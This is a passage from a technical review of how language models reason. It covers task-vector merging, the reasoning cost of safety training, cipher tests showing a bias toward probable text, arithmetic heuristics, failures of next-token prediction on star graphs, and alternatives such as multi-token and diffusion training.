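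Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few examples are enough. They tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples from either LIMA or the GSM8K training set. The LIMA version solved 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's responses 84 per cent of the time and the GSM8K version's less than 1 per cent of the time. Preference ratings like those in the original LIMA study can therefore miss large differences in reasoning.

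Raghavendra and colleagues tuned models on different numbers of GSM8K examples. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500, which suggests that style and reasoning are at least partly separate. The continued drop in reasoning errors also counts against the claim that tuning teaches only style, unless the extra examples were bringing out an ability the model already had.

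Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure this. For a task $T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they look for the shortest program $P$ that uses the model and scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Its length indicates how much information the model still needs. The base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, but a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2 per cent. So few bits are far too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the ability must already have been in the base model.

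But even programs of several gigabytes got a score of at most 58.4 per cent from the base version of SmolLM3 3B, while the tuned version reached 82.8 per cent. The tuning data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of this difference. The evidence supports the weaker hypothesis that a little tuning can bring out a lot of reasoning, but not necessarily all that a tuned model can do.

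### Adding and subtracting reasoning

If reasoning training makes a separable change to a model, researchers might be able to copy that change into another model using task arithmetic. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic operation, which is to subtract a base model's weights from a tuned model's weights. The result, called a task vector, is the change that tuning made to each weight. Researchers can scale it, reverse it or add it to another model.

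Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, used two public Qwen2.5 models that had trained on GSM8K. One had learned by imitating written solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and the other had also trained with the RL algorithm GRPO. The researchers subtracted one from the other and added the difference to an instruction-tuned model:

$$v = \theta_{\text{GRPO}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + \alpha v$$

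Both models had seen the same problems, so the subtraction should cancel what they learned about GSM8K and leave the effect of RL. A strength of $\alpha = 1$ worked best.

| Test | 1.5B model | 1.5B with vector | 7B model | 7B with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 45.1 | 47.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 38.1 |
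| BIG-Bench Hard (five tasks) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 27.3 | 28.2 |

Most scores improved, including on subjects other than maths. The paper's headline gains are larger, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K for the smaller model, but they include the effect of adding "Think step by step" to the prompt. Zbeeb and colleagues do not report how the unmodified model scored with that prompt. They also ran each test only once, and the smaller model's gain on HumanEval is about four of the benchmark's 164 problems.

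The 10-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard probably overstates how much the vector improved reasoning. Three of the five tasks are multiple choice, so blind guessing would score about 11 per cent overall. Without the vector, the model scored 6.7 per cent, so it was probably often failing to answer in the expected form, and the vector may mainly have corrected that.

Subtracting the vector from the smaller model lowered its GSM8K score to 33.4 per cent. The drop could mean that the vector contains reasoning, but subtracting a random vector can also make a model worse at maths. The reported ablations do not include a random vector of the same size.

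A reasoning vector also transfers only within one family of networks. The models need the same architecture and tokenizer, and they should share a pretrained ancestor. Individual weights have no fixed meaning, so one network's hundredth neuron might do what another's thousandth does. Models tuned from the same base mostly keep the same arrangement, and researchers can usually interpolate linearly between their weights without raising the loss much. Even then, *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that models with very different reasoning styles can be too far apart for simple addition to work well.

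*RAIN-Merging* (2026) found that the task vectors for reasoning and for following instructions are nearly orthogonal. This is weak evidence that the two are separate, because almost any two unrelated vectors with billions of entries are nearly orthogonal. Merging a reasoning model with an instruction-following model could also stop the merged model from writing the marker that ends its reasoning, so that its working appeared in its answer.

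*Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) deals with such interference by partly undoing the instruction tuning. The method averages the tuned model's weights with those of the original reasoning model, keeping as much of the tuning as it can without losing the reasoning behaviour. This compromise is needed because the two kinds of training can affect each other.

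### The safety tax

The clearest conflict is between reasoning and safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by training an instruction-tuned Qwen model on written solutions. They then trained all its weights on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One dataset had a short, fixed thought before each refusal, while the other had long reasoning. The last column of the table gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer, as judged by another model.

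| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then brief refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Then long safety reasoning | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more willing to give harmful answers, and safety training made it worse at maths and science, a loss Huang and colleagues call the safety tax. After safety training on brief refusals, the model did worse in these subjects than it had before reasoning training.

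Models that lost reasoning ability did not always become safer. A second reasoning model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on the long safety examples, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. A third, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point and became somewhat safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost less because a related DeepSeek model had written the safety examples, so the examples resembled its own outputs.

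Models can become less safe even without harmful training data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the same problem in Qwen models trained on 10,000 reasoning examples without harmful content. But the cause may be the training method rather than reasoning itself. Huang and colleagues' three models had all learned to reason by imitating written solutions, which tends to change most of a network's weights. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers improved reasoning without making models less safe.

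### Lost ability and unused ability

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. This drop includes both problems the model has lost the ability to solve and problems it could still solve but stops thinking about too soon.

Brief refusals might well cause a model to stop too soon, since they teach it to think for a sentence or two and then answer. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of problems when it reasons at length and 45 per cent when it answers quickly. If safety training makes it answer quickly nine times out of ten, its score falls to

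$$0.1 \times 90\% + 0.9 \times 45\% = 49.5\%$$

This is close to the 48.8 per cent on MATH500 in the table, even though this imaginary model has lost no ability at all.

A model that scores lower on reasoning after safety training may have lost the ability or only stopped using it. Researchers can test this by trying to recover the old score without teaching the model anything new about the problems. They could start each answer with the opening words of a long chain of thought, add a constant steering vector or sample many attempts. If the old score returns, the ability was still there. They should also test the same method on the model from before safety training, in case it improves every model.

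Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure would make this test more precise. Researchers could find the shortest program that restores the old score and compare its length with what the model needed before safety training. A few hundred bytes would point to an unused ability, while several megabytes of worked solutions would suggest that the model had to relearn something. Failing to find a short program would be weaker evidence, because nobody can prove that no shorter one exists. Huang and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results can't show how much of the drop in accuracy reflects lost ability.

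### Safety training with a lower tax

Some researchers have avoided most of the loss in reasoning ability from safety training by changing how they train models to refuse. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trained small low-rank adapters on refusals instead of adjusting all the weights. The models became about as safe as with full training and kept nearly all their reasoning performance. Rank-1 adapters, the smallest kind, gave the best balance of safety and reasoning. Refusing apparently requires only a small change to the network, and full training changes much more than necessary.

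In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Erichson and Dong trace part of the safety tax to training on responses that the model would not have written itself. They instead have the model write its own responses and learn from a frozen copy of itself that has extra safety information in its prompt. This gave a better balance between safety and reasoning than training on responses fixed in advance, especially in small models. Most of the change occurred near the start of the response, where a model starts to comply or refuse. Chen and colleagues similarly found that base and tuned models differ most in the first few tokens.

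Researchers disagree about other causes, such as the length of the safety examples. Huang and colleagues' model lost less reasoning with long examples than with brief ones, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave the better balance. The same paper describes a method that freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training. The safety tax seems to be a side effect of particular training methods rather than an unavoidable result of making models safe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, likewise recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must worsen the other. It also cautions that existing studies do not show that tuning always leaves the main reasoning circuits unchanged.

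### A conversational style that helps

Style and persona may be harder to separate from reasoning than refusals are. Tuning gives a model an assistant's point of view, which appeared in the J-space even while the model was reading the user's message. Kim, Lai and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that reasoning training leads models to simulate several points of view that question and correct one another.

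Researchers compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with those of DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model from the same base. R1 asked and answered its own questions and changed perspective more often, even after they adjusted for length. Another language model identified five perspectives in R1's solution to one chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker. That model's estimates of the number of speakers in transcripts of human debates had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual number. But debates have several speakers, so this doesn't show that the model can tell a group of voices from one careful writer who changes course.

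The steering experiment is better evidence that the style matters. Kim and colleagues examined an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and found a feature that was active on words like "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They then amplified or suppressed it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

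| Steering | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Suppressed | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Amplified | 54.8% |

Amplifying the feature doubled accuracy without changing any weights, so the model already had an ability it was not using. Randomly chosen conversational features also helped more than randomly chosen features of other kinds, but only by about 4 points.

The feature may not represent conversational style, however. People say "Oh!" when they notice something unexpected, and a model working on a hard problem also needs to notice when an approach has failed. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, in the same distilled model, made it write "wait" more often. Kim and colleagues' feature could be similar, and look conversational only because conversations contain so many surprises. When they amplified it, the model checked its results about six more times per solution, which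 is useful in a game of trial and error. (Their statistical model attributes only about a fifth of the gain to such behaviours, though it relies on counting them in the text.)

Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so the model did not depend on it much for problems it could already solve. Conversational habits may therefore help a model search for solutions without being necessary for each step of the reasoning. A test on problems that need careful calculation but little searching would help show whether this is right.

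Kim and colleagues also tested whether a conversational style helps models learn to reason. They trained small models to imitate either dialogues between several characters or ordinary solutions to the same problems, then gave both versions the same RL on Countdown. After 40 steps, a Qwen model trained on dialogues first scored about 38 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent for the version trained on ordinary solutions. For a Llama model, the scores after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. A Qwen model that skipped the imitation stage eventually caught up with the dialogue version, and developed conversational habits during RL even though it was not rewarded for them.

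This suggests that style affects which strategies a model tries, and so what RL can reinforce. But the dialogues may also have taught the models to propose several approaches and reject the bad ones, which a single voice can do too. Researchers could separate style from strategy by rewriting the dialogues as monologues that keep every mistake and correction but remove the characters.

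## Does reasoning still bear the marks of the prediction objective?

Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that habits from training can affect how a model reasons. Most of that training instils the habit of predicting probable text. The best evidence that reasoning isn't cleanly separate from this habit is that several models, including one trained to reason, did much worse when the right answer was improbable text. If the two were cleanly separate, a model that can work out an answer should do so equally well however probable the answer is.

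### Predicting failures from the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) present this evidence in a journal article on the "embers of autoregression" in language models. An earlier version, *Embers of Autoregression*, appeared in 2023. "Autoregression" here means next-token prediction. The researchers start from the task a model learned in training and infer where it should fail at other tasks. They compare this to tracing human back pain to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

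Their main example is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use it online to hide spoilers. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message is, so the probability of the message shouldn't matter. To explain why it might matter to a language model, McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})$$

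The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the letters of the cipher, and the second measures how probable the answer is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second has no effect. If the decoder leaves slight uncertainty about the letters, the second factor can determine which answer it gives.

One rot-13 test sentence said that some people's names were "chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded "punagrq" ("chanted") as "changed", which is "punatrq" in rot-13. Suppose a model's reading of the letters favours "chanted" by 19 to 1, but "changed" is 50 times as probable in the sentence. The combined odds then favour "changed" by about 2.6 to 1. If the model gets better at reading the letters, so that its reading favours "chanted" by 999 to 1, the combined odds favour "chanted" by about 20 to 1. A model can therefore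 become much more accurate without losing any of its preference for probable text.

To measure the effect, McCoy and colleagues wrote three kinds of messages. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is a probable sentence. "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" is grammatical but less probable. "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" is very improbable, but it has the same words as the second sentence, so its letters are no harder to shift. They applied the same idea to other tasks, such as moving misplaced articles back in front of their nouns ("In box the I saw key a").

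| GPT-4's task | Accuracy, probable answer | Accuracy, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Moving misplaced articles | 83% | 2% |

The researchers also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same complexity. Rot-13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than rot-12, which shifts letters by 12 places. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) but less than 3 per cent for any other shift. When it failed, it sometimes wrote a famous quotation instead, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech for one message in rot-10. GPT-4 was also much better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

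McCoy and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, mostly without letting them write out steps. They claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do the harder ones. When they asked GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step, its scores rose but both effects remained.

### A model trained to reason

OpenAI's o1 was a better test, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (RL) to train it to reason in a long chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on an early version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*

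The preference for probable answers remained in o1. On rot-13, it decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable. It was much more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. It also wrote more tokens in its chain of thought when the answer was improbable.

By contrast, the difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. The earlier models were much better at making acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1 scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, though it used far more tokens for the latter. The difference partly returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. On the most probable messages, o1 did as well with rot-12 as with rot-13, but on the others it did worse with rot-12.

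McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which probability could still affect o1. The model might be biased towards probable text when it writes each step, or towards chains of thought that lead to a plausible answer. OpenAI hid the chains from users, so the researchers could count their tokens but not read them.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of these tests on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so the results for GPT-4 and o1 are best treated as findings about older models. Several newer studies test something similar, with mixed results.

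In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models three examples of an unnamed cipher and asked them to decode another message. Models often decoded part of the message and filled in the rest with plausible words. The researchers then added noise to 40 very predictable messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59 to 25 per cent, and the score of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24 to 6 per cent. McCoy and colleagues would predict these drops, although noise could also make a message harder to decode in other ways.

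Their results for two ciphers give less support to the idea that rare tasks are harder. Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, is as simple as rot-13 but probably rarer in training text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) makes the same point about Atbash and shift ciphers in general, and reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better on Atbash than the larger GPT-4o.

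| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73% | 59% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 46% | 68% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 60% | 79% |

These scores, from Li and colleagues, suggest that reasoning training can remove or even reverse the penalty for a rare task. They don't isolate the effect of that training, though, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on both ciphers without it.

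*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on questions about sentences with several nested clauses, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones. When Claude could reason first, its accuracy on hard questions about complicated sentences rose from 18.0 to 58.8 per cent for plausible events and from 15.6 to 60.8 per cent for implausible ones. Plausibility made little difference to these scores, with or without reasoning. On easy questions about the same sentences, reasoning helped much more with implausible events. Gemini and DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern, gaining more on plausible events.

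The most recent data are on counting. McCoy and colleagues had found that models counted lists of words most accurately when the total was a multiple of ten. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models, including some from 2026, to count identical items. Each model whose limit they could measure counted almost perfectly up to some length, typically about 50 items and never more than 627, and then failed abruptly. Turning on reasoning did not change the median limit, though it typically used 224 times as many tokens.

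When counting beyond their limits, models often gave the same few round numbers regardless of the true count. A model that has lost count may be falling back on numbers that are common in text, as expected from Bayes' rule, but Dai and Fan didn't test this explanation. It also doesn't fit their other main finding, that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors. That looks more like a slip in keeping count than a preference for common numbers.

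### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

McCoy and colleagues' argument is about the problem a model solves, not how it solves it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the computational level of analysis. Any marks that training on text leaves on reasoning might also appear in the mechanism. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for the mechanism that four base models, including Llama 3 8B, use for short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68.

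Researchers used activation swaps to find the parts of a Llama model that matter for arithmetic, then narrowed these to about 200 neurons in each of the later layers. Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. Each rule adds a little to the score of some answers, and the correct answer usually gets the highest total. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

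A rule's neurons should matter most for the sums that rule covers. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on those sums fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and by less on other sums. They also tested Pythia-6.9B, which has public training checkpoints. From the earliest checkpoint that could do arithmetic well onwards, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The rules therefore don't seem to be left over from an early stage before the model learned a general method.

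The mechanism is more like arithmetic than the word "heuristics" may suggest. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers below 165. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a similar way, by combining an estimate of the total with its last digit. Such a method still counts as reasoning under the definition used here.

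Still, these rules are much narrower than the procedure children learn at school. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 does not help with ten-digit numbers. Nikankin and colleagues tested only sums in which each number was a single token, which in Llama 3 means numbers up to 1,000, and they note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Narrow rules would also help explain why Merullo and colleagues' weight edit, which removes what the model uses for few texts, made the model worse at arithmetic.

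Frequent text may have shaped these rules, but nobody has shown that it did. Nikankin and colleagues found that models get a sum wrong when the relevant neurons give the correct answer too little support, but they didn't check whether those sums are rare in training text. Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could count how often each sum appears and see whether the correct answers to common sums get more support.

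### Objective, data or writing token by token

Even if a model's reasoning is biased toward probable text, the next-token objective may not be responsible. When a text contains the rot-13 word "punagrq" followed by its translation, "chanted", a network that predicts "changed" gets a higher loss. The best possible next-token predictor would therefore decode rot-13 perfectly. A predictor falls back on probable text when it hasn't fully learned to decode. McCoy and colleagues themselves expect a preference for probable text in any system that models text, and difficulty with rare tasks in any system that learns statistically.

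People also reason better about familiar things, even though they weren't trained to predict the next token of internet text. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one problem, a bowl of soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. Both people and models often failed to say that the soup would get colder. Both also did better when asked where Chicago is relative to someone who has turned around than when asked where a painting is. People got 71 per cent of the answers right, and when people in a second group retried the questions they had got wrong, they tended to make the same mistakes.

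The researchers also looked inside open models and found some neurons that responded to a problem's structure and others that responded to its content. Disrupting the content neurons had more effect on how closely the models' answers matched people's. GPT-5.2 (87 per cent) and DeepSeek-R1 (90 per cent) were more accurate than people, and their answers resembled people's less.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. Another explanation is that models learn people's mistakes from human-written text. Either way, sensitivity to content is not unique to next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people, but they suspect that people would be less sensitive to probability than models on tasks like rot-13, because a person can follow an explicit procedure.

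Three experiments could help to separate the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train two networks on the same text, except that rot-12 is common in one version and rot-13 in the other | Each network is better at the shift it saw more often |
| Next-token objective | Train networks on the same text with different objectives | Only the next-token network strongly prefers probable answers |
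| Writing token by token | Show a model "chanted" and "changed" as options A and B, in random order, and ask for the letter | The preference for "changed" disappears |

Part of the second experiment already exists. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares next-token models with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in random order, using the same architecture and data for both. Giving both kinds of model McCoy and colleagues' tests would show whether predicting from left to right matters. But both learn to give real text a high probability, so if both were equally biased toward probable messages, the cause could still be text prediction in a broader sense. Researchers could also train a third network only to decode ciphers, with shuffled messages as common as ordinary ones. If it showed no such bias, the bias in the other two would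 probably come from learning from natural text.

### Descent or present dependence

The marks of prediction in a reasoning model could be left over from training rather than signs that its reasoning still depends on prediction. Back pain, similarly, is evidence that people descend from animals that walked on four legs, but people don't need to walk on four legs now. When a model answers a question, its weights are fixed and no loss is computed, so the objective can affect the answer only through what training left in the weights. The question is whether the model's reasoning still uses the text probabilities it learned, or whether they only interfere with it.

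The difficulty with rare tasks seems to be mostly left over from training on next-token prediction, because o1 largely overcame it while becoming better at reasoning. The preference for probable answers, however, may also help with reasoning. Karan and Du made a base model much better at competition maths just by favouring solutions to which it already assigned high probability. The model's probabilities therefore contain useful information about which solutions are correct. The preference that leads a model to turn "chanted" into "changed" may also help it choose the next step in a proof.

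Researchers could test whether reasoning depends on a model's preference for probable answers. They would give one copy of a reasoning model more RL on ciphers and word lists, with improbable answers as common as probable ones, until it did equally well on both. A second copy would get the same training with only probable answers. If the first copy then did as well as the second on unrelated maths problems, the preference was probably left over from next-token prediction and not needed for reasoning. If the first copy did clearly worse, its reasoning probably still depended on the preference.

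They would also have to check that the preference had gone. As the example with "punagrq" shows, a model can close the gap just by reading the letters more accurately. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem for the choice of cipher by giving a model random letters and asking how far someone has shifted them. Random letters fit every shift equally well, so any consistent favourite must come from the model. If a model still favoured 13 after learning to decode every shift equally well, training would have hidden the preference without removing it.

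## Can reasoning be trained without next-token prediction?

Language models' preference for probable answers is one reason to look for other ways to train them to reason. Another is that next-token prediction can fail on a simple task even when the model is trained only on that task. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a path-finding problem that is easy to solve backwards.

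### A path that next-token training misses

The problem uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from a central point. A network reads a shuffled list of the connections, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. A graph with three arms might look like this:

- 7 → 31 → 8 → 52 → 23
- 7 → 12 → 40 → 66 → 55
- 7 → 64 → 19 → 3 → 90

If the goal is 23, the answer is 7, 31, 8, 52, 23. The connections leaving 7 don't show which arm to take. But working backwards from 23 involves no choices, because only 52 leads to 23, only 8 leads to 52, and only 31 leads to 8.

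Next-token training uses teacher forcing, where the network predicts each token from the correct previous tokens rather than from its own output. This makes most of the path easy to predict without planning.

| Correct path so far | Next point | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | Trace the path back from 23 |
| 7, 31 | 8 | Copy the point that 31 leads to |
| 7, 31, 8 | 52 | Copy the point that 8 leads to |
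| 7, 31, 8, 52 | 23 | Copy the point that 52 leads to |

A network that has learned only to copy guesses the first step and predicts the other three correctly. Its average accuracy and loss per token are 83 per cent and $\ln 3 / 4 \approx 0.27$ nats. But when it has to write the whole path itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it reaches the goal a third of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found this behaviour in a small transformer, in the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and in Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. They trained each on 200,000 examples and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of correct paths when each path had five points.

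| Arms | Guessing | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |

When the researchers started the path down a random arm, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

Once a network can copy, it can learn only from whether its first step is right. To get that step right by working backwards, it has to perform every lookup correctly, because one wrong lookup makes the result no better than a guess. Suppose the network could try ten operations at each lookup. The graph above needs three lookups, so there are 1,000 combinations, but a path of 20 points needs 18 lookups and has $10^{18}$. This argument assumes that the network has to search blindly. A network that happened to try the same operation at every lookup would have only ten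 possibilities to test.

The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, and it still guessed. So copying doesn't ruin a step that the network would otherwise have learned. The network could have learned the individual lookups from predicting the later points, but copying lets it predict those points without learning any lookups.

### Two flaws with different remedies

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish the flaw in training on correct prefixes from a more common criticism of next-token prediction, that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 per cent. The accumulation of errors is a flaw in generating text one token at a time. A model that sometimes makes errors may still have learned a good plan, and a program that checks the model's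 output and backtracks could help it carry out that plan.

In the star graph, the error comes at the first step and doesn't grow. When the researchers supplied the correct first step, the small transformer almost always completed the path, even with 40 points. They argue that no checking program could extract a plan from such a network, because it never learned one. With only three arms, a program could find the path by sampling until one attempt reached the goal, but then the program would be doing the search. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), the two flaws can combine when training never teaches the crucial early choice, so the model gets it wrong and must then continue from its own mistake.

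Reversing the answers was the most effective remedy. Networks trained to write the path from the goal back to the start got at least 96 per cent of paths right on graphs with up to ten arms, and this training still used next-token prediction with teacher forcing. A model could also write the reversed path as a chain of thought before the answer. The failure therefore comes from training on answers that leave out necessary steps, much as the parity networks could learn long answers but not short ones.

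The other remedy was "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct path in the input with dummy tokens, so the network cannot copy from it and must predict every point from the graph alone. On graphs with two, five or ten arms, GPT-2 Large got 98 to nearly 100 per cent of five-point paths right. It learned the last points first, as expected if it was working backwards. But it scored zero on paths of 20 points and on graphs with 20 arms, and networks trained from scratch failed on all but the simplest graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this remedy works inconsistently, but counts its successes as evidence that teacher forcing is to blame.

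The star graph is a convincing counterexample to the idea that a model will always learn to plan if it sees enough correct answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that its relevance to ordinary text is less clear. They did not test very large models, and some base models prepare rhymes in advance, which shows that next-token prediction can teach some planning.

### Predicting several tokens at once

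The same idea of denying the network easy clues can work in ordinary pretraining. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict the next $n$ tokens from each position. The network has a shared body and $n$ output heads, one for each distance ahead:

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_{\le t})$$

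With $n = 4$, a network that had read only the start of the path in the star graph would have to predict all four remaining points. In ordinary text, the change gives more weight to tokens that determine what comes later. By the researchers' count of the terms in the loss, a token that settles the direction of the text gets a weight of $n(n+1)/2$, which is 10 for $n = 4$, and an inconsequential token gets a weight of $n$, which is 4.

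Each comparison was between models with the same number of parameters, trained on the same data with about the same computation. The scores below are for models with 7 billion parameters, trained on code and allowed one attempt per problem.

| Training data | Test | Next token only | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens | MBPP | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| 200 billion tokens | HumanEval | 22.8% | 24.0% |
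| 1 trillion tokens | MBPP | 40.7% | 43.1% |
| 1 trillion tokens | HumanEval | 31.7% | 31.6% |

Both tests consist of short programming problems. The advantage shrank with more training, though the longer run also repeated its data four times. The advantage grew with model size, and the smallest models did worse than ordinary ones.

Results on natural language were weaker. Predicting more tokens did not improve scores on multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, predicting two tokens helped after 200 billion tokens of training but hurt after 500 billion, and predicting four hurt at both points. The evidence for reasoning was better in an artificial task with polynomial arithmetic, where changing the loss improved a small model's accuracy more than roughly tripling its size did.

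Next-token prediction is one of the four terms in this loss, and the model normally generates text using only its next-token head. Gloeckle and colleagues got their best results on hard programming problems by pretraining the model to predict four tokens at a time and then fine-tuning it to predict one. Their experiments support adding to next-token prediction, at least for code, but provide little evidence about training without it.

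### Filling in masked text

Masked diffusion models go further, because they never learn to predict text from left to right. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. In training, they picked a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1, hid each token with that probability, and had the network predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides:

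$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in \text{hidden}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})\right]$$

For example, the model might read "The ___ of Germany is ___" and predict both "capital" and "Berlin". Dividing by $t$ keeps examples with few hidden tokens from counting too little. To write an answer, the model starts with every position blank, predicts them all, keeps its most confident predictions, and repeats the process for the remaining positions.

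The researchers compared LLaDA with next-token models that they trained on the same data, using up to about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. With the same amount of computation, the two kinds of model did about equally well overall on six tests. LLaDA improved faster with scale on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but did worse on questions about everyday physical situations. The two had identical architectures at 1 billion parameters, but the larger models differed slightly in size, so the comparison is reasonably fair, though not exact.

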